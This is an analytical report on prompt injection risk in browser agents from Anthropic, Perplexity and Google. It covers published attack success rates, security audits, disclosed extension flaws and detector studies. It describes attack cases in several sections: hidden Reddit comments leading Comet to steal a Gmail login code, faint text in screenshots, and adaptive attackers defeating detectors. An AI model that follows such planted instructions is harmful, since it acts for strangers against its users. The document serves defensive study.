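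The table shows the main results. All were measured with extended thinking (written reasoning before the model acts) except the November figures, measured without it, and the pilot figures, for which Anthropic doesn't specify the setting.

| Published | Model | Test | Model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Not named | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker using known techniques | 8.0% | 1.4% |
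| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Professional testers' attacks, 129 environments | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Professional testers' attacks, 129 environments | 3.70% | 0% |
| August 2026 | Opus 4.5 | Professional testers' attacks | 17.6% | 16.7% (November 2025 safeguards) |
| August 2026 | Opus 5 | Professional testers' attacks | 3.8% | 0% |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Professional testers' attacks, 110 environments | 2.64% | 0% |

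### One model on two tests

For the general release, Anthropic ran the old evaluation again. No attack succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even with the probes and classifiers off. Anthropic then retired the evaluation because it could no longer show which models resisted attacks better.

Anthropic then ran the newer test on Opus 4.5, by now an old model. The model failed 17.6% of the time on its own and 16.7% of the time with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025. The second figure is about 12 times the 1.4% rate Anthropic gave for Opus 4.5 when it launched the beta that month.

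The two measurements differ in more than the attacks, which limits how far anyone can compare them:

| | November 2025 result (1.4%) | August 2026 result (16.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Automated combinations of known techniques | Stronger attacks from professional testers |
| Attempts | 100 per environment | 10 per environment, in the system cards' account of the test |
| Software around the model | The Chrome extension | Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, in the system cards' account |
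| Extended thinking | Off | On |
| Denominator | Attacks that the model encountered | Attacks that reached the model |

Extended thinking can change attack rates substantially, and the direction is hard to predict. It raised Opus 4.8's unprotected rate from 17.8% to 31.5% but lowered Opus 5's from 4.30% to 3.70%. Models with similar denominators can also encounter different numbers of attacks. Opus 4.5 encountered fewer than the newer models because of how it went about its tasks, but a higher share of those it encountered succeeded. Anthropic also changed its grading. The model used in November to judge whether attacks succeeded was no longer available, and its replacement, combined with human review, produced fewer false positives. That would tend to lower the newer rates, so it can't explain the increase.

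The clearest evidence is that the November safeguards helped little on the new test. They had stopped more than four-fifths of the automated attacker's otherwise successful attacks, but only about one in twenty of the professionals'. Anthropic had probably developed the safeguards to counter known techniques, and the automated attacker was built from known techniques too. The 1.4% figure was accurate for that attacker. But anyone who had thought of the professionals' attacks in December 2025 could have expected them to succeed against the same agent about one time in six, and no published figure would have warned its users.

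Today's rates might not hold up either. Anthropic's testers found the attacks in the newer test by working against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on later models. It warned in the May card that these transferred attacks might miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8. The same must be true of weaknesses specific to Opus 5 and to auto mode, because the testers were not trying to get past either. Anthropic still described the browser test as adaptive in July, but its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, omits the word and explains where the attacks came from.

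The September card also shows that a better attacker can sharply raise the attack success rate. Gray Swan, the testing company whose attacks OpenAI also uses, had built an automated attacker for programming tasks, and 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer, on a wider range of attacks. Against the same model on the same 40 scenarios, 90.93% of the new attacker's attempts succeeded without probes and 18.21% with them. Anthropic considers this test very generous to the attacker, which had trained on those scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. The test also covered programming, where the agent meets different content than in a browser.

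The improvement is still real. On the professionals' attacks, unprotected success rates fell from 17.6% for Opus 4.5 to 3.8% for Opus 5 under one set of conditions, and protected rates fell from 16.7% to zero. An attacker using last year's methods would succeed much less often against the 2026 product. The rates measure an agent's resistance to a particular collection of attacks, so they are most useful for comparing models tested on the same collection under the same settings.

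A low attack rate doesn't show how often the safeguards wrongly interrupt ordinary tasks. Anthropic's July and September cards give no matching count of those interruptions with their browser results.

### When an older model answers

Fable and Mythos are two versions of one model. Fable, the version on general sale, has extra safeguards against misuse in fields such as hacking and biology. When one of these safeguards detects a risky request, an older model can answer instead. According to the September card, Anthropic included these fallbacks in its browser test for the first time, which complicates the results because more than one model may have answered.

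Without the prompt injection safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded (2.64%). In 20 of those 29, the model that followed the attacker's instructions was Opus 4.8, which had taken over because the content looked like hacking. Opus 4.8 took over in only 11% of all attempts, so about one attempt in six succeeded when it was answering, compared with fewer than one in 100 when there was no fallback. The two groups of attempts involved different content, so the gap isn't purely a difference between the models. But the fallback, a safeguard against hacking, clearly exposed the user to prompt injection by handing the session to a model with a known weakness.

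With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1. One succeeded against the earlier Fable 5, also after a fallback to Opus 4.8, for a rate of 0.09%. In the general release announcement less than a week earlier, Anthropic had put the rate for Fable 5 with all safeguards at 0.3%. The runs used different effort settings (medium by default in August, high in September), and rates this small depend on a handful of successes. Anthropic checked the successful attacks in both cases by hand and classed them as low severity.

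A single company created this interaction, and it can find and correct such interactions because it owns the misuse classifier, both models and the software that switches between them. A deployer that licensed one fixed model would have had less control over it but might have had a simpler system to test.

Anthropic has continued to replace its models since then. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card, but that it was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

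### Flaws in the extension

Security researchers have also found ways to control Claude in Chrome without fooling the model. The best documented is ShadowPrompt. Koi Security, which sells protection against risky browser extensions, reported it to Anthropic on 26 December 2025. By Koi's count, Claude in Chrome then had more than three million users.

The extension accepted instructions from any web address that belonged to claude.ai, Anthropic's own site. One such address hosted a CAPTCHA, a test for telling people from bots, supplied by another company, Arkose Labs. A flaw in Arkose's component let a hostile website run its own code at that address. Together, the two mistakes let any page the user visited send Claude an instruction as though the user had typed it, without the user clicking anything or being asked for permission. Koi warned that an attacker could have read the user's files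 or sent email in the user's name.

Anthropic confirmed the report within a day and fixed the extension on 15 January 2026. Koi advises users to run version 1.0.41 or later. Anthropic closed the report on 27 January, then reopened it two days later because the supplier's flaw still endangered people with older versions of the extension. Koi reported that flaw to Arkose on 3 February, and Arkose fixed it on 19 February.

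Anthropic made both the model and the product in this case, but the attack depended on a supplier, Arkose. Koi's timeline contains no report to Arkose in the first 39 days. Arkose fixed the problem 16 days after it received a report. The delay is a small example of a responsibility gap in a product that appears to have only one maker.

In May 2026 LayerX, another browser security company, disclosed a flaw known as ClaudeBleed. Claude's extension trusted any code running on the claude.ai page without checking where it came from, so another extension, even one with no special permissions, could give Claude commands and bypass the user's confirmations. Anthropic responded by limiting outside callers to a fixed list of built-in tasks.

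The restriction was incomplete. IANS Research's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Could Give Attackers Access to Gmail, Calendar* (2026) reports that Manifold Security told Anthropic on 21 May that another extension could still start those tasks, because Claude's software didn't verify that a click had come from the user. Some of the nine tasks read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reports that Manifold rated the flaw high in severity by default and critical for users who had switched on "Act without asking". In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task.

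The Hacker News (2026) examined version 1.0.80, confirmed the problem and reported that no patch was available as of 14 July, eight versions after Manifold's report. OffSeq, a service that tracks vulnerabilities, says Anthropic had acknowledged the report and was treating it as part of a broader issue. OffSeq also lists a second finding, a way to open Claude's side panel with confirmations already off, which could not do harm on its own. Both July findings are narrower than ShadowPrompt because they require the user to have already installed a malicious extension.

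These are ordinary software flaws, and the attack rates don't count them. In Anthropic's browser test, the hostile text is on a page, where Claude is trained to distrust it and the probes can examine it. In ShadowPrompt, it arrived as the user's own request, so a model with a true attack success rate of zero would have been just as exposed. Claude had no reason to distrust the request, and a classifier that compared Claude's actions with it would have found that they matched.

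Engineers can sometimes eliminate flaws of this kind, whereas retraining a model against prompt injection usually only makes an attack less likely to succeed. Koi tested the extension three days after the January fix and found that the attack no longer worked. The Manifold findings show that a fix can also leave part of the problem behind. A safety case for Claude in Chrome therefore needs separate evidence about the extension's code, and owning the model does very little to provide it.

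### What remains of Willison's objection

The later results address much of Willison's complaint about the 11.2% rate. With current safeguards, Anthropic's published rates are between zero and 0.3%, against attacks considerably stronger than those that beat the old protections. But Willison asked for complete reliability, which Anthropic doesn't claim. *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, its guidance for users, says "The risk is not zero." A test with no successful attacks in 1,290 attempts also doesn't mean that the true rate is zero.

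Anthropic has also changed how much it asks of users, which was Willison's other concern. In the pilot, acting without approval was an experimental option. At general release, automatic approval became standard: Claude carries out the actions that the classifier rates as safe and stops at the rest. Users no longer have to judge every click, but the classifier's mistakes now affect far more people. In July, the approval box protected users on the default setting from the flaw that Manifold found. If the flaw was still there in late August, that protection depended on the classifier, even though the attacker's task would have looked like the user's own.

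The test conditions don't match every customer's product either. The system cards report on Claude running inside Cowork. Claude in Chrome's side panel now works that way on the Max, Ultra and Team plans, and is gradually changing for Pro subscribers. Enterprise customers keep the older version until an administrator enables the new one. The guidance gives the same rate for all of them, less than 0.08% for Opus 4.8. It attributes this rate to testing that "combines known effective attack techniques", which seems to describe the retired automated attacker. But the number matches the July card's one success in 1,290, which came from the professionals' attacks.

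Users still have to decide where to let the agent work. Anthropic strongly advises against using it to manage financial accounts, handle legal documents or medical information, or access work accounts that contain sensitive company data. It recommends a separate browser profile with no access to sensitive accounts, and it tells users that they remain responsible for what Claude does for them. Yet in its general release announcement, Anthropic promotes Claude in Chrome for internal dashboards and vendor portals, using the customer's existing logins. It would be much easier to make a safety case for the recommended uses alone than for the product as Anthropic advertises it.

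In its guidance, Anthropic also advises users to avoid sites with content from unknown sources. But the example of prompt injection in its announcement begins with a user asking Claude to draft email replies, and an inbox contains many messages from people the user doesn't know.

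## Perplexity's Comet: one product, several companies' models

Perplexity sells the Comet browser and its assistant under its own name, but the assistant may run on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, which sell competing browser agents. Perplexity is therefore in much the same position as a small firm that builds an email assistant on a licensed model, though on a far larger scale.

### Which models run the agent

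Perplexity's help pages are more specific about the models in its search engine than about those in Comet's agent. Perplexity's *What advanced AI models are included in my subscription* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 alongside Sonar, a search model Perplexity developed from the open model Llama 3.1 70B. Users can pick a model for a search or let Perplexity choose. Only subscribers to the $200-a-month Max plan can pick Claude Opus, according to Perplexity's description of its Pro plan.

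Comet has a mode called Max Assistant, which Perplexity's page on the Max plan says runs on "cutting-edge reasoning models" and routes each request automatically. The page doesn't name the models. Tom's Guide's *I switched from Chrome to Perplexity's Comet* reports that its reviewer could choose whether GPT-5, Claude 4 or another model powers the browser. That choice may cover only the model that answers questions in the sidebar, not the one that clicks and types.

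The same reviewer writes that Perplexity has no AI model of its own, which is roughly right. Perplexity has Sonar, and *Perplexity's new Computer is another bet that users need many AI models* reports that its executives have described running modified versions of open Chinese models to answer queries. Sonar and these modified versions all began as other companies' models. Computer, the agent since added to Comet's assistant, launched with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 as its core model and Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT 5.2 in supporting roles, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity Computer bundles rival AI models into one agentic workflow system*.

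Perplexity controls Comet's browser and agent software, but not the underlying model. It decides how page text reaches the model, which tools the agent has and when the agent asks the user for approval. Perplexity can't retrain GPT or Claude after an attack, but it can switch to another company's model, which OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to do in their own products.

Having several models also makes a safety case harder to write, because the argument has to hold for every model that might handle a request. Perplexity told users on an older help page that they could use outside models "just as you would in their original platforms". That advice was about search and would be misleading for an agent, because the licence may not include the model maker's safeguards.

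### An audit before launch and a flaw after it

Perplexity had Trail of Bits test Comet in April 2025, about three months before the launch on 9 July. The testers divided the system into two zones: the user's computer, with its cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which host the chats and agent sessions. They then looked for ways the assistant's tools could carry private data from one to the other.

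The firm built five working attacks from four techniques. It disguised text on a page as guidance on how to summarise the page, a security check, system instructions or a message from the user. In each attack, if a user asked for a summary of the hostile page, Comet would have sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker. Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, credited the firm with helping it "identify and close these gaps before launch".

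On 25 July, 16 days after the launch, Brave reported a flaw that a user could trigger in the same way. In Brave's demonstration, the user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page where a stranger had hidden instructions in a comment. The assistant collected the user's email address and a one-time login code from Gmail, then posted both as a reply on Reddit. The attacker could then use them to take over the user's Perplexity account.

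Perplexity acknowledged the report on 27 July and made a first fix. Brave tested it the next day, found it incomplete and sent more details. On 11 August Brave gave Perplexity a week's notice of publication, and on 13 August a final test suggested the flaw was gone. Brave published its account on 20 August. It later added a note that further testing had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, and that Brave had reported the problem again.

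Perplexity says it fixed the flaw and knows of no compromised data, according to Particle.news' *Brave Says Perplexity’s Comet Still Vulnerable to Prompt Injection After Patch*. This conflicts with Brave's account less than it seems to, because a patch can stop the demonstrated attack but leave close variants working, and Brave's later note was about the general type of attack. The lack of known victims is also weak evidence that there were none, because a hijacked agent's actions look like the victim's own.

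Brave has a commercial interest because it sells a competing browser, and it found the flaw while comparing Comet with the agent it was developing for its own assistant, Leo. But Brave published the August test result that favoured Perplexity. Trail of Bits, which Perplexity was paying, had also already found much the same weakness.

Brave found a related problem on 1 October and told Perplexity the next day that it would publish. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* explains that Comet let users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. An attacker could put text too faint for a person to notice into an image. Comet extracted the text and passed it to the model along with the user's question, without marking which was which. More than two months after Brave's first report, Comet still had the same mistake in another part of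 the product.

### Whether the model or the product failed

The known flaws divide up as follows. The last comes from the AI Agent Index, whose entry on Comet lists reported vulnerabilities.

| Flaw | The product's part | The model's part |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail theft in the April 2025 audit | Comet didn't treat outside content as untrusted | It followed text that posed as instructions |
| Hidden Reddit comment, July 2025 | Comet mixed page text with the user's request | It followed the comment |
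| Faint text in screenshots, October 2025 | Comet mixed text from the image with the user's question | It followed the text |
| Hidden interface that could run commands on the user's computer | Perplexity's software exposed the interface | None needed |

In the first three cases, both the product and the model failed. The product failed first, by not clearly separating outside text from the user's request. Separating them would not have been enough on its own, and Brave advises treating the model's output as potentially unsafe even when they are separated.

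One of Trail of Bits' attacks used a fake warning that happened to contain spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected the spelling, the agent identified the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. The product handled both versions the same way, so the difference must have come from the model, and Perplexity's engineers could not have predicted it by reading the company's own code.

Brave suggested four remedies, all of which a deployer can implement without changing the model. The browser should separate the user's instructions from page content, check each proposed action against the user's request, ask the user before any sensitive step, and keep agentic browsing apart from ordinary browsing.

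That may be why nobody publicly blamed a model supplier. Neither Brave nor Trail of Bits names the company whose model followed the planted text, and both took their findings to Perplexity. The feared argument between supplier and deployer didn't happen, at least in public, and Perplexity answered for the whole product. But a supplier nobody names has less reason to find out why its model followed the text. Trail of Bits notes that agents with similar access face similar attacks, so an explanation would have been useful to other deployers that license the same model.

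### A detector between the page and the model

Since Perplexity couldn't retrain the main model, it built a detector to screen pages before that model reads them. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Perplexity marks every tool that can return text written by outsiders, including those that read web pages, emails, calendar events and uploaded files. When the agent uses one of these tools, the software takes the raw text and discards any AI-written summary, because a planted instruction may already have influenced it. The software then splits long pages into chunks, which the detector examines in parallel while the main model plans its next step.

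If the detector finds an attack in any chunk, the software withholds the whole page and gives the agent a short notice that something was blocked. The notice leaves out the hostile text because an agent that tried to describe the danger to the user might follow the instructions in it. The software also sends doubtful cases to a slower, more capable model.

To train and test the detector, the researchers built 14,719 sample pages, modelled on 100,000 anonymised records from an agent with millions of users. In both clean and hostile pages, they included harmless features that resemble attacks, such as the hidden form fields many sites use for security. Otherwise a detector could have scored well by treating all hidden text as an attack. Average accuracy across more than 20 models fell from 90.2% on pages without these decoys to 81.2% on pages with three.

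Perplexity's detector caught 84.1% of the attacks in the test, and 97.8% of the pages it flagged were hostile. It took less than a second per page. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the general-purpose models, caught about 80% and, with extended reasoning, was too slow for someone waiting at a browser. Zhang and colleagues concede most of the other models would match or beat their detector if trained on the same data. Perplexity's advantage was the data, which it had because it ran the product. OpenAI and Anthropic also learn from attacks on their agents, but a company can get this part of their advantage without owning a model.

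The detector still missed about one attack in six. Its overall score fell from 0.905 to 0.788 out of 1 when attackers put instructions in parts of a page that hadn't appeared in its training. It was designed only for text, although Brave had reported the screenshot flaw the month before. Lasso, a security company, then tested the released detector and got past it 36% of the time within hours using standard techniques, according to eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps*. That figure is for the detector alone, and in Comet an attack also has to get past the main model and any request for approval.

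### Attacks from the real web

The 2025 benchmark consisted of invented attacks. In October 2026 Perplexity and researchers from Purdue and Rutgers universities published a successor, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used pages that a deployed browser agent, presumably Comet, had read over about a year. After checking and anonymising the pages, the team kept 32,187 that contained real planted instructions, on news sites and in shared documents, forums and emails. New combinations of technique, location and goal kept appearing, and the total rose from 481 by the end of 2025 to 614 by September 2026. A safety case that relied on tests from December 2025 would not have covered the 133 added later.

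The collection process also provides rare evidence about false alarms in live use. The agent's existing classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages. The researchers added other suspicious pages, removed duplicates and had three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google vote on whether each page tried to redirect an agent. Of almost 1.1 million pages, 58,036 passed the vote. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those, roughly nine in ten of its flags would have been false alarms by this stricter standard. The earlier detector's 97.8% came from a test in which hostile pages were common. They are rare on the real web, so even a low error rate on clean pages produces more false alarms than detected attacks.

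For the new study, Perplexity trained two much smaller detectors, one for text and one for screenshots. Each hostile page in the training set came with a copy that was identical except for the attack, so the detectors had to learn what an attack looks like rather than what sort of page tends to contain one. The text detector wrongly flagged between 1.35% and 7.40% of clean pages, depending on the input format. GPT-6 Astra, the best general-purpose model in the test, wrongly flagged about 14% to 15%. The text detector also cost about 18 cents per 1,000 pages, against at least $18.95 for the leading commercial models.

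A model can recognize an attack when asked and still follow it while doing a task. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to classify pages and, separately, to carry out tasks on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, the same model had identified the page as an attack when asked. Claude Opus 5.5 both flagged and followed the instruction on 15.83% of pages, compared with 1.59% for GPT-6 Astra. The test counted even partial compliance, such as adopting a tone the attacker had asked for, so many of these lapses were harmless. For a deployer that can't retrain its model, these results are a reason to screen pages in a separate step rather than rely on the model to catch attacks while it works.

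### When the attacker keeps trying

Chen and colleagues also measured how much protection the detector adds against an adaptive attacker. Their automated attacker started with an instruction found on the real web and revised it based on the agent's responses, making up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks. The table shows, for some of the models, the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded. The last column covers only attacks that had to change something in an application, such as sending a message, rather than just alter the agent's answer.

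| Agent's model | Original attack | After up to 64 attempts | Attacks that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with Perplexity's detector | 1.37% | 84.18% | 66.67% |

GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, look equally safe against the original attacks, but GPT-5.5 is much harder to redirect with the revised attacks.

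The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages that carried the original attacks, but it reduced the attacker's final success rate only from 93.55% to 84.18%. It did slow the attacker down, as the success rate after eight attempts was 60.35% with the detector and 78.91% without it. The detector also blocked 6.93% of clean pages, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 97.85% to 91.21%.

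Changing the model mattered much more than adding the detector. Attacks succeeded on about 31% of tasks with Sonnet 5 and no detector, compared with 84% with Flash-Lite and a detector. Perplexity can choose the model, but only from those that other companies have already trained to resist attacks. If users or automatic routing choose the model for a task, that choice also determines how well the agent resists attacks, probably without users knowing it.

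These rates are not estimates for Comet. The researchers ran the models in a simulated environment and gave the attacker detailed feedback that a stranger planting text on a forum wouldn't have. They also didn't test the detector in front of Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.5, where the two defences together might do better. Whatever the true rate, it is worrying that the agent also finished the user's real task in 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something despite the detector. The user would have seen the expected result and had little reason to check further.

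### How much the agent does alone

The AI Agent Index rated Comet's autonomy at level 4 or 5, the top of its scale. Its researchers couldn't decide between the two because they never saw the agent ask for approval. Users could watch the agent's steps and stop it at any time, but the researchers found little opportunity to give it feedback while it worked.

This doesn't fit well with other descriptions of the product. In a December summary of Perplexity's defences, Evoke Security (2025) writes that Comet asks for confirmation before sending an email, changing a calendar or placing an order. ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* describes an update that made the assistant ask permission before logging in or completing a purchase. Perhaps the Index's researchers tried no task that required approval, or tested Comet before the update. The agent may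 also have failed to ask when it should have, which an outsider can't rule out without published tests.

The Index found no published safety results for Comet from Perplexity and no outside testing. Trail of Bits had finished its audit in April 2025, but its account didn't appear until February 2026, so customers could not have read about the most relevant test of Comet during its first seven months on sale. Perplexity has since published the larger *BrowseSafe++* study, in which it is unusually open about the weaknesses of its detector. Neither that study nor the audit gives an attack success rate for Comet as customers use it.

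Perplexity also runs a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. This suits a deployer that doesn't control its main model, because researchers can attack the finished product without knowing whose model it uses. The bounty works only if the company judges the reports well. In October 2025 the security firm ActiveFence reported that hidden prompts could make Comet show users phishing links. Perplexity later reclassified the flaw as more serious, according to ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025).

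### Amazon objects to the agent

Website owners don't supply any part of Comet, but its agent acts on their sites, and one of them, Amazon, went to court over it. Amazon's public fight with Perplexity over shopping by agents began in November 2025, according to Campbell's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (2026). *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that a court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping tools from Amazon in March 2026.

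On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the court considered Amazon unlikely to show that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that, in the court's view, it is the user who accesses the site, through the agent. The judges added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

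Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the August ruling in place on 10 September. Rijo concludes that no statute now lets retailers bar such agents. That seems too strong, because the ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before a case is decided, and Amazon could still win on fuller evidence or other grounds.

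Even with the law on its side, a shop might struggle to recognise Comet's agent. The AI Agent Index found no documentation of how Comet identifies itself to websites. Its requests appear to come from the user's home internet address, and outside accounts suggest that it identifies itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. A retailer can search its product reviews for planted instructions and delete them, but it can't easily keep the agent away from any it misses.

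The court's reasoning fits an agent that buys what its user asked for, but it is harder to apply when a planted review has led the agent to buy something else, because the agent is then following a stranger's instructions while using the user's account.

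## Google's Gemini in Chrome: owning the browser as well as the model

Google can change both Gemini and Chrome. Perplexity can't retrain most of the models behind its own browser, Comet, and Anthropic, which trains Claude, has to run its agent inside Chrome. Chrome carried about 66% of global web traffic in the third quarter of 2025, according to Cloudflare figures in PPC Land's *Chrome auto browse lets AI agents book travel and fill forms alone*. Google decides what a web page, an extension or an agent may do inside the browser, and it sends out fixes through automatic updates. It also runs the store where Anthropic and OpenAI offer their Chrome extensions.

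### The rollout

Google added Gemini to Chrome for US desktop users in September 2025, as an assistant that could summarise pages and compare tabs. The browser agent, auto browse, followed on 28 January 2026 for US subscribers to Google's AI Pro and Ultra plans. 9to5Google's *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro* (2026) explains that the model runs in Google's cloud while the clicking and typing happen on the user's device.

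On 30 July Google connected auto browse to Gemini Spark, another of its agents. According to Google's *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome*, Spark can use the customer's logged-in accounts and saved passwords, with permission, and hands sensitive steps such as payments back to the customer. *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android* (Dsilva, 2026) announced auto browse for paying Android users in the US on 18 August, although *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026) dates its arrival on Android to May. Desktop users in India got it in October (Cubbins, 2026, *Google expands Gemini in Chrome to Android in India*). On 3 December Google extended it to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the US and India.

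### One task through the layers

Google published its security design, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), on 8 December 2025, seven weeks before the launch. The design assumes that the main model, or planner, is "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection because it reads web pages. Google trains Gemini on known attacks and marks page text so that the planner will give it less weight than the user's request. Most of the design, though, deals with what happens if the planner follows an attacker's instructions anyway.

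Suppose a user asks the agent to add the ingredients from an online recipe to a basket on a grocer's site. Under the recipe, a stranger has left a comment meant to make the agent fetch a login code from the user's email and pass it on.

Chrome first has to determine which origins the task involves. An origin is roughly one website, and is also the unit used by the same-origin policy. The planner proposes origins, and a separate gating function, which is never exposed to untrusted web content, decides whether they are relevant. In the full design, the recipe site would be read-only and the grocer's site read-writable, so the agent could click and type only on the grocer's site. Chrome can withhold everything else from the model, including adverts and other frames that a page embeds from unrelated sites. The comment still reaches the model because it is part of the recipe site.

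A classifier checks the page for planted instructions while the planner works, and Chrome won't act on content that the classifier has flagged. If the classifier misses the comment and the planner follows it, the planner will try to open the user's email. Email is a new origin, so a variant of Google's User Alignment Critic has to approve it first. The critic, a second model built with Gemini, compares a proposed action with the user's goal. It sees only a description of the action, never the raw page, so the comment can't reach it directly. Reading email also has no obvious connection with buying groceries. After a rejection, the planner can try another plan, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.

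The planner could also leak information by writing it into a web address. Ordinary code prevents this by restricting model-written addresses to known, public ones.

An attacker might write a subtler comment that tells the agent to choose an expensive brand of olive oil. The grocer is already on the list, and adding an item to the basket would look to the critic much like what the user asked for. Anthropic's action classifier also has difficulty detecting a bad action that resembles the task. The remaining protection is at checkout, where the agent should stop and the user may notice the price.

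The table separates the decisions in this design from the means of enforcing them.

| Protection | What decides | What ordinary code does |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to planted text | The planner's training | Marks page text as untrusted |
| Page screening | A trained classifier | Stops actions based on flagged content |
| Site limits | A gating function; for new sites, a variant of the critic | Withholds data from other sites and refuses to act on them |
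| Addresses written by the model | A fixed rule | Allows only known, public addresses |
| Check on each action | The critic | Carries out only approved actions |
| Banking and medical sites | A fixed list | Asks the user before the agent opens a listed site |
| Saved passwords | The user | Keeps the passwords out of the model's direct reach |
| Purchases, messages and similar steps | Largely a model's judgment | Pauses for the user when the check is triggered |

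The critic is a separate model from the planner but not fully independent of it. A hijacked planner still writes the proposal that the critic reads, which gives an attacker some indirect influence over the critic. Both models are also built with Gemini, so an attack that works on one may work on the other.

The site limits also wouldn't stop an attack like the resignation letter, where the hostile email is in the same account the agent needs for its task. In that case, Google's design would depend on the classifier, the critic and the user's answer to a confirmation request, much as OpenAI's and Anthropic's designs do.

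### What Google built first

Parker writes that the first version tracked only the read-writable set, so Chrome didn't yet enforce the published design's separate limit on what the agent could read. In April, Bawa (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* that the team was tuning the protections based on real use of auto browse. In August, Berschadski (2026) restated the design for business customers in *Future Mode Part 2* but didn't mention whether Google had added the read-only set.

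According to Berschadski, Chrome's history labels the background pages that the agent visited as the agent's own. This would help an investigator tell the agent's actions from the user's, though it can't show whether the agent was following the user's instructions or someone else's.

Google's descriptions of the confirmation step vary in strength. In December Parker wrote that the agent "will try to pause" before making a purchase or sending a message. Berschadski writes that Chrome requires human approval before any high-stakes action. Two weeks later, Dsilva told Android users that the agent was designed to ask before "some sensitive tasks". A safety case could rely on Berschadski's version only if ordinary code recognised every high-stakes action, but Parker describes a mixture of fixed rules and classifiers that Google is still improving.

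### Why a browser rule is different from training

An agent with free use of 20 logged-in sites could carry data along 380 routes, from each site to any of the other 19. If a recipe site is read-only, a grocer's site is read-writable and the agent can use no other sites, the only route left is from the recipe site to the grocer's. An attacker who hides instructions in a comment on the recipe site can't open another route by rewording them, provided that the list of permitted sites is right and the code enforcing it works.

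Supporting that claim doesn't require a representative sample of hostile comments, because it concerns what the agent can reach, not how it responds to particular words. Trained defences don't support an equivalent claim. Anthropic's November 2025 safeguards did well against an automated attacker but badly against professionals. An attacker shouldn't be able to get past a limit the browser enforces just by wording the attack better. Parker therefore presents the site limits as something engineers can audit and reason about within the browser.

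But a model still helps draw up the list. If the gating function wrongly lists email as necessary for a grocery order, Chrome will enforce that list. Google would have to measure how often that happens, and the result would again depend on the tasks and attacks it chose. The design's advantage is that the model making this decision hasn't read the attacker's text.

The limits make the agent less useful. For example, a tenant might ask the agent to do whatever the landlord's latest email requires, and the email might say to fill in a form on a property manager's website. A critic without access to the email has little basis for deciding whether the form is part of the task or an attack, because the tenant asked the agent to follow instructions in a message. Blocking the site would stop the agent from completing an ordinary errand, but approving any site that a message mentions would provide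 very little protection.

Hiding embedded frames could cause similar trouble when a shop uses another company's booking form or payment page. Open-ended research, such as finding quotes from several plumbers, requires many new sites and a decision about each one. Confirmations also require somebody to be present, which reduces the benefit of handing over the task. Parker acknowledges that Google expected to adjust the limits to reduce "unnecessary friction". The limits may hinder many tasks only slightly. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, added a similar restriction to an open-source browser agent and report that the agent stayed useful and ran only slightly slower.

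### Flaws in the Gemini panel

Rules in code fail when the code is wrong, and the Gemini panel had a flaw rated high severity (CVE-2026-0628) before auto browse launched. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that a malicious extension with only basic permissions could take over the panel.

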